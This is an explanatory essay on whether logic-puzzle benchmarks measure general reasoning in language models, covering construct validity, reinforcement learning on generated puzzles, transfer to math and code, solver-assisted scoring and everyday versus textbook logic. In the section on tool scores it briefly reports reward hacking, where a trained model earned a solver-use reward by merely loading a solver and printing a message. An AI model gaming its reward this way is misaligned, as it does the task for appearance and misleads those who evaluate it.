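A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as intelligence directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several things to look for:

- The items should cover all the important parts of the ability (content validity).
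- Scores should go together with scores on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity), but not with scores on tests of different ones (discriminant validity).
- The test should be relevant to situations outside the test (ecological validity).

In a review of 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for similar abilities.

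Researchers hold two opposing views of what puzzles measure. Lin and colleagues treat logic grid puzzles as a clean test of the core reasoning skills that planning and scheduling also require. If they are right, a model that improves at puzzles should also improve at other tasks that require deduction.

The other view is that a model can get better at solving puzzles without improving at much else. A zebra puzzle contains every fact the solver needs, and all its clues are true. The solver never has to weigh doubtful evidence or notice that a rule has exceptions, so the puzzle doesn't test much of the reasoning people do at work or at home.

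### Do puzzle rankings match other rankings?

Lin and colleagues report that their ranking of models matches the rankings on MATH, a set of math problems, and LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. They conclude that logical reasoning is "highly correlated" with other kinds of reasoning, but they give no correlation coefficient.

Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the three benchmarks measure the same skill. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Scores on different benchmarks can likewise rise together because they increase with model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analyzed results from a public leaderboard with the statistical method that psychologists use to find the abilities behind test scores. The method produced one dominant "ability" that seemed to reflect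 little more than model size. It disappeared when Kearns used a statistical model that accounts for size separately.

For ZebraLogic, training for long reasoning is more likely than model size to explain why the puzzle rankings match those for math and code, since larger models did little better on the hard grids. OpenAI's o1 had this training, which would help with math and code as well as puzzles. The matching rankings therefore can't show whether the training improved one general skill or several separate ones.

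Models that are good at one task and bad at another are more informative. In Meituan's 2025 tests, the model with the highest ZebraLogic score solved only 2% of the Sudoku puzzles, although both tasks require satisfying a list of strict rules. On Puzzling-Bench, GPT-6.1 was better than Claude Opus 5.5 at wordplay but worse at logical deduction.

Models tend to fail on the same Puzzling-Bench puzzles. Sharma and colleagues built a team of models by repeatedly adding the one that solved the most puzzles the team had missed. Opus 5.5, the second-best model overall, added only one solved puzzle. But these shared failures could occur without a general reasoning ability, because every model would fail on very hard or faulty puzzles.

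### Do generated and human-written questions rank models alike?

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) gives some idea of how well generated and human-written tests can agree, although it tests factual knowledge instead of logic. Majurski and Matuszek had language models write new questions about passages from twelve existing question sets. They then tested a range of models on both the new questions and the human-written ones, most of which a language model had reworded to make sense without the passage.

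The table shows how closely the results agreed on multiple-choice questions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

| Model that wrote the questions | Agreement on accuracy | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.75 |

The accuracy figures partly reflect differences between the question sets, because each data point is one model's score on one set, and an easy set can raise both scores. Agreement on ranking also depended on the format, falling from 0.91 to 0.61 for the five models combined when the questions were open-ended.

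GPT-4.1 mini's questions failed because they were too easy. Nearly every model scored close to 100%, perhaps because the questions' length and detail helped models find the answer. When scores barely differ, they can't closely track scores on any other test. ZebraLogic now has this problem with the leading models, regardless of what it measured in 2025.

Agreement between riddles and logic grid puzzles would probably be lower than 0.74, because people and models in this study wrote questions about the same passages, while a riddle and a grid puzzle have hardly anything in common.

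### How puzzles train models

Generated puzzles are useful for training because a program can check any number of answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each puzzle several times and a program gives every attempt a reward, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. A common method calculates how strongly to encourage each attempt:

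advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. Training therefore needs puzzles that the model solves on some attempts but not all, and a generator can adjust their difficulty.

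Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SynLogic*, did this with 35 kinds of task, including Sudoku, ciphers and zebra puzzles. They capped the difficulty at a level where DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini could still solve some puzzles within ten tries. They then trained two Qwen2.5 base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions.

After training on about 33,000 puzzles, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 52.9% of new puzzles of the same kinds, up from 1.6%. Its score on AIME 2024, a math competition, rose from 4.5% to 19.6%, although the training included no math problems.

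These gains overstate how much the model learned about logic, because a base model also has to learn how to answer a question properly. Qwen's instruction-trained version is a fairer comparison. It scored 12.0% on the puzzles and 10.0% on AIME, and on the easier MATH 500 it did about as well as the puzzle-trained model (82.2% versus 82.0%).

### How far does the training transfer?

In a better-controlled test, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the 32-billion-parameter base model for the same number of steps, one on math and coding problems and the other on math, coding and puzzles.

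| Benchmark | Subject | Without puzzles (%) | With puzzles (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 18.5 | 28.6 | 10.1 |
| KOR-Bench | Reasoning with little outside knowledge | 58.6 | 65.0 | 6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 55.2 | 57.5 | 2.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 34.5 | 35.8 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 39.5 | 40.7 | 1.2 |

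Liu and colleagues took some of their task types from the two benchmarks with large gains. They found no identical puzzles, but the model had been trained on similar ones. The three small gains could be due to chance.

Still, puzzles made up more than a quarter of the second model's training problems, so it probably reached the same level in math and coding with less practice in those subjects. This suggests that the skills used in puzzles and math overlap, but not much.

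Two benchmarks rank the following pair of models in opposite order, which supports the narrower view of puzzles. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the model that Liu and colleagues trained only on puzzles scored 25.5%, and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 19.2%. On AIME 2024, the puzzle-trained model scored 19.6% and the Qwen model scored 72.6%.

*SAT-RL* first taught a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs for logic solvers, using 1,260 worked examples. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 1,575 of SATBench's yes-or-no puzzles. The reward included a bonus for translating a puzzle's conditions into a correct formula.

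After training, the model's score on other SATBench puzzles rose from 14.1% to 97.2%. The untrained model scored below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, mostly because of formatting: a program could read fewer than a fifth of its answers. A better comparison is a model trained on the same puzzles with access to tools but no incentive to use solvers, which scored 83.5%.

The model's score on Enigmata, which it had not trained on, rose from 33.9% to 59.9%. The comparison model reached 47.9%. On AIME 2025, the trained model gave 212 correct answers in 240 attempts, up from 208 before training. As with SynLogic, the training helped much more with other puzzles than with math, although the model already scored 87% on AIME before training and had little room to improve.

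Some of Enigmata's answer checkers contain mistakes. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trains on 161,213 puzzles from a corrected version. In two puzzle families, the original checker accepted only one stored solution even when others were valid, which would penalize a model for correct reasoning. The paper also removes the crosswords, because a program had assembled them with made-up filler letters. These three families account for 120 of the 1,901 puzzles in *SAT-RL*'s test, too few to explain the 26-point gain.

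### What happens to a benchmark after models train on it?

Training a model on one family of puzzles can make its score on that family a poor guide to how it will do on other puzzles, even if the test puzzles are new. After training on SATBench puzzles, the small Qwen model beat Claude Sonnet 5 on SATBench by 97.2% to 93.0%, but Claude Sonnet 5 was ahead on Enigmata by 72.5% to 59.9%.

The same concern applies to ZebraLogic. SynLogic takes its zebra puzzles directly from earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who created ZebraLogic, so a high ZebraLogic score from a model trained on SynLogic would be weak evidence of general reasoning.

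### What does a score with tools measure?

A model that can hand the search to a solver program mainly has to translate the clues correctly. Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral (2025), in *Logic.py*, tested this with Llama 3.1 70B:

1. The model defines what a solution looks like, for example six houses that each have a different name and phone.
2. It writes each clue as a condition. For "Bob uses a Xiaomi phone", it refers to the house where the name is Bob and requires the phone there to be a Xiaomi.
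3. A program converts these conditions into a form that a solver can use, and the solver searches for a grid that satisfies them.
4. If the model's code has a syntax error or no grid fits, the process starts again.

With a solver, Llama's accuracy on ZebraLogic rose from 24.9% to 91.4% overall, and from 6.0% to 88.9% on the harder puzzles. Llama evidently interpreted nearly all the clues correctly, so its low score without a solver came mainly from failing to search for the answer or keep track of it.

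Kesseli and colleagues compare their result with o1-preview's 71.4%, but the two scores measure different things. A model without tools has to interpret the clues and work through their consequences in text, whereas a model with a solver only has to interpret them, and it gets another chance if its translation of the clues contains a contradiction.

*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* uses a different solver and also asks the model to correct a translation that allows more than one grid. With this system, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model solved 97.9% of ZebraLogic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 84.75% of the larger ZebraExtreme puzzles, after solving none of them on its own.

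Translation gets harder in long puzzles too. The Mistral model's score fell to 60.0% on ZebraExtreme. If its small chance of mistranslating a clue were the same in both sets, a drop this large would require about 24 times as many clues per puzzle, or roughly 250, far more than a grid of at most 80 cells should need. The model therefore probably made more mistakes per clue in long puzzles, although some attempts may have failed for other reasons, such as the output limit.

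A correct answer doesn't prove that the model translated the puzzle into a formula correctly, especially when the answer is only yes or no. *SAT-RL* reports that without the bonus for a correct formula, the model still answered 91.2% of the SATBench puzzles correctly, but only 80.6% of its formulas matched the puzzles. Some of its programs earned the reward for using a solver by merely loading one and printing a message.

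Translation is also harder without ZebraLogic's templates, which is probably one reason even models that could run code did poorly on HyperLogic's Hard set.

### Everyday and textbook logic

If someone tells you, "You may have cake or fruit," you would naturally conclude that you may have cake. This doesn't follow in standard logic, because the statement would also be true if only fruit were allowed.

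*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 such inferences, 20 for each of ten patterns. Four were reasoning models. The other three had no special training for long reasoning but were prompted to reason step by step. The table shows how often each group's answers matched the everyday judgment, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

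| Inference is acceptable in | Example | Reasoning models (%) | Other models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of logic | It is raining. If it rains, the ground is wet. So the ground is wet. | 100 | 99.2–100 |
| Textbook logic only | You ought to recycle the bottle. So you ought to recycle it or burn it at home. | 2.5–22.5 | 25.0–66.7 |
| Everyday logic only | You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | 12.1–40.0 | 47.9–92.9 |
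| Neither | It is raining. So it is raining and cold. | 100 | 80.8–100 |

The reasoning models scored perfectly in cases where the two kinds of logic agree and much worse in cases where they differ. Two of the models had counterparts from the same model families without reasoning training, and both counterparts matched everyday judgments more often in those cases where the two kinds of logic differ.

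The low scores don't necessarily show poor reasoning. The prompt asked whether one statement "follows from" another, and many of the models' answers were correct by the standards of formal logic. When the prompt instead asked what people would naturally infer, the reasoning models' agreement with everyday judgments on the disputed problems rose from 9–31% to 49–76%. The models could often use the everyday reading when asked, though the two OpenAI models did so only about half the time.

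The everyday answers are also uncertain, because Ozeki and colleagues based them on well-known examples from logic and linguistics and haven't yet tested them on a large group of people. One of their patterns goes from "You may take the train" to "You may also not take the train". Many people would accept that inference, but someone could reasonably say it depends on the situation.

Puzzle training could plausibly push models toward textbook logic. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, the statement "If Ann is a knave, then Ben is a knight" counts as true whenever Ann is a knight, whatever Ben is. Ozeki and colleagues include this pattern among the inferences that people reject in everyday life. A model that followed everyday usage would get some of these puzzles wrong and lose the reward.

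Nobody has shown that puzzles cause the effect. Reasoning models also train on a lot of math and code, which could cause it instead. Liu and colleagues trained one model with puzzles and one without, and comparing the two on the 200 inferences would test this directly. If the model trained with puzzles matched everyday judgments less often, the puzzles would be the likely reason.
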